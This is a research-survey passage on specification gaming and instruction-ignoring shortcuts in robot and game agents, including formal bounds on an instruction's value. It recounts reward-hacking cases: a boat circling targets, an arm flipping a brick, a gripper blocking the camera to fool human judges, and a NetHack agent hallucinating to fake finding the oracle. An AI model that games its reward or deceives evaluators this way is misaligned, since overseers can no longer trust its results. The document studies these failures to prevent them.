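# Specification gaming through generic subroutines in instruction-following agents

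## Instructions, rewards and behaviour that ignores the instruction

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that receives a request in words, observes its surroundings and acts to carry out the request. Such agents may play text games, move through simulated houses, steer robot arms or write software. Developers usually train these agents rather than program their behaviour by hand, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Sometimes a single behaviour, such as grasping the nearest object, scores well under nearly every request in training. An agent can then collect most of the reward without learning what the words mean, and its score may be no different from that of an agent that did learn.

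### Agents, policies and two ways of training them

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a paragraph of game text, and chooses an action. It chooses according to its *policy*, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, ending when the task succeeds or time runs out.

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from reward, a number the environment gives it after an action. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*). The agent tries actions, and the learning algorithm makes those that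 led to high returns more likely.

In *imitation learning*, the learner receives no rewards and instead learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, it learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. In *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained policies this way for a benchmark of 130 simulated robot tasks, using 50 demonstrations per task recorded by people steering the robot remotely. Researchers check afterwards whether the robot reached the goal, such as getting the bowl into the drawer, but the result is not used in training.

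An *instruction-conditioned policy*, written π(a | s, ℓ), chooses an action a based on both the state s and the instruction ℓ. Typically, a neural network turns the words and the image into lists of numbers and computes the action from both.

In reinforcement learning, the reward has to depend on the instruction, and defining such a reward takes some work. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained agents to move coloured blocks around a small grid in response to 990 possible instructions, such as a formal equivalent of "put a red circle north of a blue square". An episode lasted 30 steps and succeeded if the final arrangement of blocks satisfied the instruction. To write the reward by hand, they had to decide what "north of" meant, and they chose the cell immediately above. They also tried a *reward model*, a second network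 that learned from examples to judge whether an arrangement satisfied an instruction.

Nothing in this set-up requires the policy to use the instruction ℓ. Training makes the policy's actions depend on ℓ only to the extent that this dependence raises the return or, in imitation learning, improves the prediction of the demonstrator's next action.

### A robot in front of a single drawer

Suppose a robot arm stands in front of a cabinet with one closed drawer. A person tells it "open the drawer", and a program gives a reward of 1 if the drawer is open at the end of the episode and 0 if it is not. Over many thousands of episodes, the cabinet's position, the lighting and the shape of the handle vary, but the instruction stays the same.

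Two quite different policies do perfectly here. One connects the word "drawer" to the object and the word "open" to the pulling movement. The other pulls any drawer handle that comes into view, and would do so if the person had said nothing. Both earn 1 every time, so the reward gives the learning algorithm no reason to prefer the policy that uses the words, and more episodes of the same kind supply none. (How much an agent loses by ignoring the words depends on how well the scene predicts the request, a condition that has an exact mathematical form.)

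Adding a second drawer distinguishes the two policies. If the person names each drawer equally often, a robot that always pulls the nearer handle succeeds in about half of the episodes. Asking for a cup on top of the original one-drawer cabinet also distinguishes them, because a robot that ignores the instruction still opens the drawer.

Demonstrations for real robots can have the same flaw as this imaginary training room. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *LangForce* that operators usually collect them by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet".

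Even when there are many drawers, a robot that goes to the wrong one may have ignored the instruction or used it incorrectly. *IA-VLA* (2025) trained a robot on 12 drawers, with one instruction for each drawer and 50 demonstrations per instruction. When an instruction contained unfamiliar parts, the robot sometimes went to the wrong drawer even though an added image-processing step had highlighted the correct one.

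### Terms for the problem

*Grounding* means connecting the words of an instruction to the objects, places and actions they refer to, so that different words lead to suitably different behaviour. The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 work on symbol grounding. The *Report of 2017 NSF Workshop on Multimedia Challenges, Opportunities and Research Roadmaps* (2019) summarises that work as tying the meaning of words to sensing and acting in the world. A robot has grounded the word "drawer" if it pulls the drawer because the word refers to that object.

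A *generic subroutine* is a behaviour that earns reward under many different instructions and that the agent carries out whichever one it receives. For example, "pull the nearest handle" is a generic subroutine in a room where most requests concern the nearest drawer. An *instruction-blind policy* is a policy whose actions do not depend on the instruction, either because it never receives one or because it has learned to ignore it, so π(a | s, ℓ) is the same for every instruction ℓ. Such a policy can still be complex, because it can react to every detail of the scene.

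*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the block upside down. They count both the reward and the choice of training environment as part of the specification.

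In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trained with a correct reward learns a goal that fits that reward in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in the video game CoinRun, where the agent gets its reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

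*Shortcut learning* is the broadest of these terms and also covers systems that take no actions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other corners. New pictures with the same layout could not reveal this, because shape and position still gave the same answer.

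The handle-pulling robot could carry more than one of these names, and researchers disagree about where the borders run.

### Three things a high score can mean

An agent that scores well on instructed tasks may have understood the instructions, in the limited sense that it connects their words to what they refer to. It may instead have treated each instruction as an arbitrary label for a practised task, or ignored the instructions.

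The drawer example shows how these possibilities differ. Suppose the robot has also trained with a red drawer on the left and a blue drawer on the right, and the person may name either.

| What the robot learned | One drawer | Red and blue drawers in their usual places | The same drawers with places exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find the drawer that the words describe | Opens it | Opens the named drawer | Opens the named drawer |
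| To treat "red drawer" as a label for "pull on the left" | Opens it | Opens the named drawer | Opens the other drawer |
| To pull the nearest handle | Opens it | Right about half the time | Right about half the time |

Removing the instruction would identify the robot that pulls the nearest handle, since its behaviour would stay the same. This test would not distinguish the robot that uses labels from the robot that understands the instruction, because both need the instruction equally.

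Experiments have found all three possibilities. Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a tenth of their 990 instructions from one training run and found that the agent did as well on those as on the ones it had practised, which a policy that memorised one label per instruction could not do. The instructions came from a small artificial grammar, so the result is good evidence of grounding within that grammar but little evidence about everyday English.

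In the original LIBERO study, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the robot learned. They concluded that the encoded sentences had served mainly to tell one task from another. Even a very small policy can do well on this benchmark with a label instead of a description. *MINERVA* (2026) searched for the smallest policy that still solves LIBERO and arrived at a network of 0.54 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* that this network receives a task number in place of words and succeeds in 95.1% of attempts.

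Sun and colleagues trained versions of one imitation-learned policy on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, giving it no instruction, a sentence, or an arbitrary code in place of a sentence. They then tested each version in rearranged kitchens. The version with no instruction succeeded in 11.3% of attempts, because it picked a task at random when a scene allowed several. The version given codes succeeded in 37.4%, and the version given sentences succeeded in 55.6%, even though the test sentences used wordings it had not seen in training.

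The last step is hard to interpret. A code that identifies the task already specifies what the policy should do, so the further 18 points probably come from other information in the sentences, perhaps the similarity between "open the drawer" and "open the door". Every task in the test had also appeared in the demonstrations. Handling a new wording of a familiar request takes more than reading a fixed label, but it does not show that the policy can carry out a new request.

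An instruction can also send a robot to a remembered place, as "red drawer" does in the middle row of the table. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements and are built on pretrained image-and-text models. They kept a scene unchanged, asked for a different object and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three models went to the place used in the scene's original task. The other three usually went to where the requested object had been during training, whether or not it was still there. A robot that remembers places and one that looks for the object make the same reach when every object is where it was during training.

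### Why the difference matters to a user

Users will eventually ask an agent for something its tests left out. A high test score helps predict how the agent will respond only if it earned that score by using the instructions it was given. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), for example, a simulated robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, it still reached for the usual spot and grasped at air.

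A policy that ignores its instruction can still look competent. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) checked every episode against all ten tasks that the scene allowed, to distinguish failed attempts at the right task from smooth completion of the wrong one. When the English commands failed, no episode ended with any of the ten tasks complete, because the robot had attempted the right task and missed. Under Greek commands, which the researchers were teaching the policy to follow, 42 episodes ended with some other task complete. In 29 of those, the robot had fallen back on a well-practised habit of putting the bowl on top of the cabinet.

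An agent that acts skilfully but ignores its instruction can do more harm than one that lacks the skill to act. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which an agent had learned to follow a guide that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When paired with a guide that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as capably and accumulated penalties, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have left it with a score near zero. Similarly, a robot that works handles well but ignores the request will sometimes open the wrong drawer, while one that cannot work a handle leaves the cabinet as it was.

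### How the evidence divides

The evidence is easiest to weigh when grouped by method. Some researchers reasoned formally about when an agent loses anything by ignoring an instruction. Others recorded cases as they came across them. Experimenters have removed the instruction, changed it while keeping the scene the same, or changed the reward, and some have tried remedies.

In all these groups, agents trained by reward should be considered separately from agents trained by imitation. Many recent robot studies, including those of Sun and Zhang and their colleagues, use demonstrations. A policy trained only on demonstrations never receives a reward, so it cannot have learned its habits by exploiting one. If it ignores the instruction, that is probably because the scenes in its demonstrations already revealed the task. Its failures show what a policy can learn when instructions are predictable,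 but only experiments with reward-trained agents can show whether reward produces the same failures.

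## Theory: when ignoring the instruction costs little or nothing

Most training sets fall between the room with one drawer, where ignoring the instruction loses no reward, and the room with two, where it loses about half. The exact loss can be calculated from how often each request occurs in each scene and how wrong guesses are scored. Whether an agent will actually ignore its instruction when the loss is small is harder to establish, because that depends on the course of training.

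### What an instruction is worth

The *value of the instruction* is the best return an agent could earn with the instruction minus the best return it could earn without it. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π over the training episodes, then

V = max J(π(a | s, ℓ)) − max J(π(a | s)),

where the first maximum covers policies that receive the instruction ℓ and the second covers instruction-blind policies. V is never negative, because a policy that receives an instruction can always ignore it.

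The idea comes from decision analysis, where Howard first defined the value of information in 1966. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study what training encourages an agent to do. The paper calls an observation *material* if removing it lowers the best utility that any policy can reach, so an instruction is material exactly when V is above zero. Every optimal policy must then respond to the instruction, because no blind policy is optimal. When V is zero, as in the one-drawer room, at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction, but others may still use it.

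Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal diagram is sometimes enough to show that an observation has no value. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades, and gender has no influence on grades, so the predictor gains nothing from knowing an applicant's gender. A diagram alone can't show that an instruction has no value, because the reward depends directly on what the person asked for. Showing that requires counting how often each request occurs in each scene.

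### One hundred episodes

Suppose a robot can carry out every task flawlessly and has time for one attempt per episode. It earns one point for completing the requested task and nothing otherwise. In 80 of its 100 training episodes, the scene allows only one task. In the other 20, the scene allows two, and the person is equally likely to ask for either.

A robot that follows its instruction succeeds in all 100 episodes. The best policy that ignores the instruction succeeds in the 80 unambiguous episodes and guesses correctly in about 10 of the others, for a success rate of 90%. Following the instruction therefore raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 90% figure might well attribute the failures to poor grasping.

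In a new building where every scene allows two equally likely tasks, the robot that follows instructions still succeeds every time, while the blind one's success rate drops to 50%. Neither policy has changed, but they behave differently in many episodes in the new building, compared with few in the training set.

With this all-or-nothing reward, the value of the instruction is simply the chance that the best guess about the task is wrong:

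V = 1 − Σ p(s) max p(t | s),

where p(s) is the share of episodes with scene s, and max p(t | s) is the probability of the most common task t in that scene. Other rewards give other values, even when the scenes and requests stay the same. If the robot earns half a point for completing the wrong task, the blind policy collects 80 points from the unambiguous episodes, 10 from its correct guesses and 5 from its wrong ones. It now scores 95, and the gap has shrunk to 5 points.

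| Setting | Points for following the instruction | Points for the best blind policy | Value of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training mix | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Two equally likely tasks in every scene | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Training mix, half a point for the wrong task | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Training mix, one point deducted for the wrong task | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Training mix, with time to complete both tasks | 100 | 100 | 0 |

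In the last row, the robot opens both drawers, and the reward checks only whether the requested one is open. This is the purest form of a generic subroutine. A designer can close the loophole by also scoring what the robot does beyond the request. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks, reserves 20% of the score for a finishing stage in which the robot must avoid unrelated actions.

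### How much the actions can depend on the words

Information theory can describe the same situation without using reward. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The instruction's entropy is 0 bits in a scene with one possible instruction and 1 bit in a scene with two equally likely instructions. In the 100-episode example, the average uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. This average is the conditional entropy H(ℓ | s).

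The chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits, a bound that *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits to Hellman and Raviv, among others. With 0.2 bits, the limit is 0.1, which is exactly the 10 points lost in the example. If the uncertain scenes had favoured one task nine times out of ten, a blind policy would have lost less than the limit allows.

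A second bound concerns the actions themselves. Imagine an observer who can see the scene and the robot but cannot hear the instruction.

1. Before the robot moves, the observer's uncertainty about the instruction is H(ℓ | s).
2. After the robot acts, the remaining uncertainty is H(ℓ | s, a).
3. The reduction is the *conditional mutual information* between action and instruction, I(a; ℓ | s) = H(ℓ | s) − H(ℓ | s, a).
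4. Instructions are distinct items, so the remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero. It follows that I(a; ℓ | s) ≤ H(ℓ | s).

The observer in the example learns all 0.2 bits by watching which task the robot performs if the robot always follows its instruction, and learns nothing if the robot is blind. The two policies therefore differ by only 0.2 bits per episode over the training set.

Lian and colleagues use this bound to explain why robot policies ignore language. When the camera image nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | s) is close to zero, so the mutual information is too. They conclude that a model then cannot learn to use language for anything beyond what the image already provides.

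That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. The bound limits how strongly actions and instructions can be associated in the training data, and it applies equally to policies that understand every word. In the one-drawer room, the mutual information between instructions and actions is exactly zero both for a robot that understands "drawer" and for one that pulls any handle. Such data do not rule out grounding, and a robot may already know the word from earlier training.

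H(ℓ | s) also depends on whether we count sentences or tasks as instructions. If people phrase each request in eight equally common ways, the entropy over sentences rises by 3 bits, but a blind robot succeeds as often as before, so the instruction is no more valuable. Counting tasks avoids this problem.

### Measuring a training set by its scene entropy

Guo and colleagues count tasks in this way. They define *scene entropy* as the uncertainty about the training task T once the initial scene S is known:

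H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the fraction of demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the fraction of those that perform task t. A scene description includes the objects, their approximate positions and visible conditions, such as whether a bowl is empty, but not the instruction or the goal. Scenes that differ only by small random shifts in an object's position count as the same scene, and paraphrases of an instruction specify the same task.

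When every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula becomes simpler. A scene with K equally common tasks has an entropy of log₂ K bits, and each scene counts in proportion to its number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They fall into six groups that share a starting scene, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks:

H(T | S) = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4
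= 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107
= 3.782 bits.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues calculate a scene entropy of 0.880 bits for the LIBERO robot benchmark, averaged over four very different sets of ten tasks. The Spatial and Object sets have zero bits because each scene goes with a single task. The Goal set has 3.322 bits because all ten tasks share one scene. The Long set, which contains longer tasks, has 0.200 bits.

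The best possible success rate of a blind policy follows from these numbers. With ten equally common tasks, an entropy of 0.200 bits is possible only if eight tasks each have their own scene and two share one. LIBERO's Long set is therefore a real counterpart of the 100-episode example. The best blind policy would succeed in 90% of attempts on Long, 100% on Spatial and Object, and 10% on Goal. A model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions came close to these limits on Long and Goal, with success rates of 86.0% and 9.8%.

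A blind policy could average 75% across LIBERO's four sets. On RoboFollow's training tasks, it could complete the requested task only 8% of the time, because it can be right about one task in each of six groups, or 6 of the 75 tasks. Following the instruction can therefore add up to 25 percentage points on LIBERO and 92 on RoboFollow's training tasks, provided that the robot attempts one task per episode and earns nothing for a wrong one.

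Scene entropy alone does not determine how often the best blind policy succeeds. A benchmark in which 88% of episodes offer two equally likely tasks and 12% offer only one also has a scene entropy of 0.88 bits, but its best blind policy succeeds in 56% of episodes rather than 75%. An average can hide a mixture of sets that barely need language and sets that are impossible without it.

Scene entropy also depends on what people ask the robot to do, not on what it could physically do. A kitchen with ten drawers has zero scene entropy if every demonstration opens the top one. Adding objects to a scene does not make the instruction necessary until people ask for them.

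### From information to training loss

The bound on mutual information leads directly to a bound on the training loss of an imitation-learned policy. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first derived the loss bound in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, and many of the same researchers restated it in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In *APT*, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action a from a camera image v and an instruction ℓ. The loss is the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ), which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did.

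The lowest loss such a policy can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the action, H(a | v, ℓ). A policy that sees only the image can get down to H(a | v). The difference between them is again the mutual information, since H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v). If the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, then

L(image and instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(image and instruction) + ε,

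where each L is the lowest achievable loss. In the 100-episode example, treating each episode as a single choice, the policy with the instruction reaches a loss of 0 and the blind policy reaches 0.2 bits.

The proof depends on the assumption about ε, which is an empirical claim about robot datasets. Xu and colleagues support it by pointing out that a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, and that demonstrations of different tasks seldom contain similar images. They argue that most individual images are therefore enough to predict the instruction with near certainty.

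An image taken halfway through a demonstration often reveals the task because it shows where the arm is heading. Suppose a demonstration in front of two drawers has 100 images, and the arm's direction becomes visible after the fifth. Averaged over all the images, the uncertainty about the instruction is only 0.05 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can then come within 0.05 bits per image of the best possible loss and still open the wrong drawer half the time, because it has to choose a drawer during the first five images. A small difference in loss therefore does not guarantee a small difference in success. High scene entropy does not guarantee a large loss penalty for ignoring the instruction either, since it describes only the start of an episode.

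In *APT*, Xu and colleagues next write that the image-only policy is simpler because it does not depend on the instruction. They infer that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its loss, favours the image-only solution when the part of the network that generates movements starts from random values. The 2025 version goes further and states that the shortcut causes the final model to be the image-only policy. Neither paper proves this step. It is a plausible hypothesis about how learning proceeds, but the inequality above compares only the best policies of each kind and does not show which one training will find.

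They propose to train on images alone first and add language afterwards, and they reason that the network will then learn to use language because doing so can still lower the loss. But in ordinary training, a policy that has settled on the image-only solution can also lower its loss by using the instruction, and by the same amount, at most ε. If the two procedures produce different results, the cause must be something the bound leaves out, such as the order in which a network learns things or the damage that early training does to its knowledge of language.

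Xu and colleagues present evidence that the starting point matters. On simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, their policy succeeded in 56% of attempts after ordinary training and in 84% when they first trained the movement-generating part on images. The benefit also varied with how they connected that part to the language model. The test measures how well a robot copes with new objects, so it supports their account of the shortcut only indirectly. It does show that a dataset's entropy alone does not determine how well a policy will handle instructions.

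Pretraining can give a policy the knowledge it needs to follow an instruction, but the policy may still base its actions mostly on the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined robot policies whose internal activity reliably revealed the object named in the instruction, yet the words contributed little to the choice of action compared with the image.

### The same problem in meta-learning

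Researchers in *meta-learning* encountered a closely related problem several years earlier. A meta-learning system trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a new one from a handful of examples. Those examples correspond to the instruction, because they specify the task, and the new input on which the system must make a prediction corresponds to the scene.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) observed in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that if one function can solve all the practice tasks, the system can ignore the examples. They call tasks *mutually exclusive* when no single function solves them all. For instance, one task may require the answer 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, while another requires the reverse. A picture of a cat then does not determine the answer, so the system has to consult the examples. If the tasks are not mutually exclusive, the system may reach what they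 call complete memorisation, where the prediction ŷ carries no information about the examples D once the input x and the network's learned parameters θ are known, or I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0. This is the definition of an instruction-blind policy, with the examples in place of the instruction.

Yin and colleagues isolated the cause in an experiment where the tasks were to predict points on waves of 20 different heights, given a few example points from each wave. Two standard methods learned this easily and coped with new heights. The researchers then added the wave's height to the input, so that the input alone identified the task. Both methods stopped using the example points and did badly on heights they had not practised. The extra input made the practice tasks no harder, but it removed the need to learn to use the example points, which the test required.

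In a more realistic experiment, the system had to estimate how far an object had turned from its standard position. It trained on 50 objects and was then tested on 15 new ones, whose standard positions it could learn only from examples. The same training procedure sometimes produced a system that used the examples and sometimes one that took the shortcut of memorising the 50 objects. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting values and the random order of the data.

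In one respect, training favoured ignoring the examples more strongly than it favours ignoring a robot's instruction. The systems that memorised the objects had a lower training error than those that used the examples, perhaps because a few pictures determine an object's standard position less precisely than memory does. An instruction usually specifies the task exactly, so a policy that ignores it can at best match the training loss of a policy that uses it.

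These studies also cast doubt on the idea that the blind solution is the simpler one. Yin and colleagues argue that memorisation needs a more complex model because the parameters must store everything needed for every practice task. They therefore discouraged it by penalising the information held in the parameters, which reduced the average squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26 for one method and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the other. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021), by contrast, describes a single function for all tasks as the simplest way to solve them.

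The disagreement arises because "simple" can mean using fewer inputs or storing less. A blind policy uses fewer inputs, but it has to store which task belongs to which scene. That takes almost no memory for one cabinet with one drawer, but for thousands of scenes, reading the instruction may take less memory than storing the list. If so, the preference for simplicity that Xu and colleagues rely on could favour blindness in a small dataset and work against it in a large and varied one. None of these papers tests this for robots.

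Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, use the entropy argument to design tasks. They alter the correct answers at random, applying the same alteration to a task's examples and its test questions, so a system can undo the alteration only by studying the examples. They prove that if the altered answer still identifies both the original answer and the alteration, the uncertainty about the answer given the input rises by exactly the entropy of the alteration. Swapping "cat" and "dog" on a coin toss adds one bit. Asking a robot for one of two drawers at random has the same effect.

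On a set of everyday photographs, Rajendran and colleagues found 30% accuracy on new tasks when the answer labels were fixed. Accuracy rose to 43% when they shuffled the labels but kept the same groups of pictures, and to 46% when they also mixed the pictures into new groups. Most of the gain thus came from shuffling the labels, which made the examples necessary, and the greater variety of tasks added little.

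Rajendran and colleagues' results on handwritten characters show that blindness is avoidable even without this change. With fixed labels and training stopped early, all their systems reached 98% accuracy on new characters. Yin and colleagues had earlier tested the same learning method on the same collection of characters, also with fixed labels, and it reached 7.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. The comparison is imperfect because Yin's test asked the system to choose among 20 characters and Rajendran's among 5. Still, both sets of tasks permitted memorisation, and only Yin's led to it. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that enough training data can lead a system to the general solution despite the shortcut.

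### What changes when the agent learns from reward

The loss bound applies only to imitation. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is the value of the instruction, meaning how much more reward the agent can earn by using it. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the reward as R(s, a, i), where i is the instruction. Entropy puts an upper limit on the value of the instruction but no lower limit.

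To see the limit, take a blind policy that guesses the most likely instruction at the start of each episode and then behaves exactly as the best instructed policy would. It loses nothing when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, it loses at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. The chance of a wrong guess is at most half the conditional entropy, so

V ≤ (highest return − lowest return) × H(ℓ | s) / 2.

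If the scene nearly determines the request and returns stay within a fixed range, an agent that ignores the instruction can lose only a little reward. An agent can also lose nothing by ignoring it when the scene leaves the request wide open, for example if opening any drawer earns the reward or there is time to open them all. An imitation learner in that scene would still benefit from reading the instruction, because the demonstrator pulls a different handle depending on the request, but a reward-trained agent would not. Training on reward therefore leaves more room for specification gaming than imitation does, since the scoring as well as the scene can make the instruction unnecessary.

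Demonstrations and rewards also correct a learner differently. Suppose a robot habitually pulls the left drawer, whatever the request. When the person asks for the right one, a demonstration shows the robot's learning algorithm what the robot should have done, whereas a reward of zero shows only that the attempt failed. If a reward-trained robot never tries the right drawer, it never learns that following the instruction would raise its success rate in that room by 50 percentage points. A reward-trained agent that explores too little can therefore keep ignoring instructions even where this greatly lowers its success rate.

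In another respect, reward is the better training signal, because it removes a shortcut that imitation allows. An imitation learner can lower its loss by inferring the request from where the demonstrator's arm is going, but that clue disappears when the robot has to act alone. A reward-trained agent generates its own movements in training, so its arm position depends only on its own earlier choices, and it cannot raise its return by inferring the request from that position.

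*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* builds on *instruction relabelling*, which makes a failed episode useful by giving it an instruction that the agent did fulfil. A robot that pulled the left drawer when asked for the right one would receive credit for "open the left drawer". This supplies more reward but does not necessarily make the words more informative. If the robot always pulls left, every relabelled episode in that scene carries the same instruction, so the conditional entropy among those episodes is zero again.

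## Recorded cases: agents that found shortcuts in games and simulated bodies

For years, researchers have recorded the strangest results from agents they trained on reward. Almost none of the agents in the older cases received an instruction. Each had a single task, fixed by its reward, so these cases provide evidence about how training leads to shortcuts but little about how agents respond to instructions.

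### A boat, a brick and a camera

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

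Circling would have earned the same reward if someone had asked the boat to win the race, finish last or avoid the targets, as long as the reward was still the game score. In that sense circling is a generic subroutine, although nobody gave this agent an instruction.

The robot arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it had a more complex reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and put it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one. They therefore added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and gave 1 for the completed stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that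 high only if the arm was holding it.

One draft of these rewards measured the brick's position from the wrong point, so the arm could earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick. Under another draft, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues found these faults by watching the arm and then corrected the reward. Their final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

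Human judges can be fooled too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents without a hand-written reward. A person watched two short clips of the agent and picked the one closer to the goal, a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the model's scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges see depth.

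Loops like the boat's also occur in other games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would call the main goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear case from the strategy game StarCraft II. The reward counted damage to enemy units, including their shields, and one of the game's races has shields that regenerate. The agents learned to damage these enemies, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again instead of killing them.

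### The hallucinated oracle

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, wanted to give a NetHack agent some common sense about what counts as progress. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which one it preferred. A reward model learned these preferences, and the agent trained on a weighted sum of two rewards:

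r = α₁ × r(language model's preferences) + α₂ × r(game task).

In one task, the game gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts but almost never left the first level.

The agent learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, and then to kill and eat it. Monsters look like other characters to a hallucinating player, so the agent stood beside a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The success check used only the neighbouring character's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

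An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result *misalignment by composition*, because combining two rewards that each produced acceptable behaviour on its own led to the hallucination strategy. The success check was faulty from the start, and the language model's preferences made the agent good enough at surviving and fighting to exploit it.

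The behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt given to Llama 2, the language model that judged the messages. When the researchers reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning nearly the same, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score. The agent never saw the prompt, so it was neither following nor ignoring an instruction. The rewording changed the reward, which changed the strategy that training found. Testing two wordings shows that this can happen, but it isn't enough to predict which wordings are safe.

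### Playing Atari without looking at the screen

Some Atari agents ignored nearly all the information available to them, including the picture of the game. The original Atari console had no source of randomness. In the standard research version of its games, every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of moves always led to the same outcome, so an agent could score well by memorising and replaying one good sequence.

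Machado and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences of moves it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random move to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison they cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Their answer was *sticky actions*, which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action ten times, the chance that all ten changes take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. An agent that watches the screen can see that a move went wrong and correct it. The table gives average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves from the screen image.

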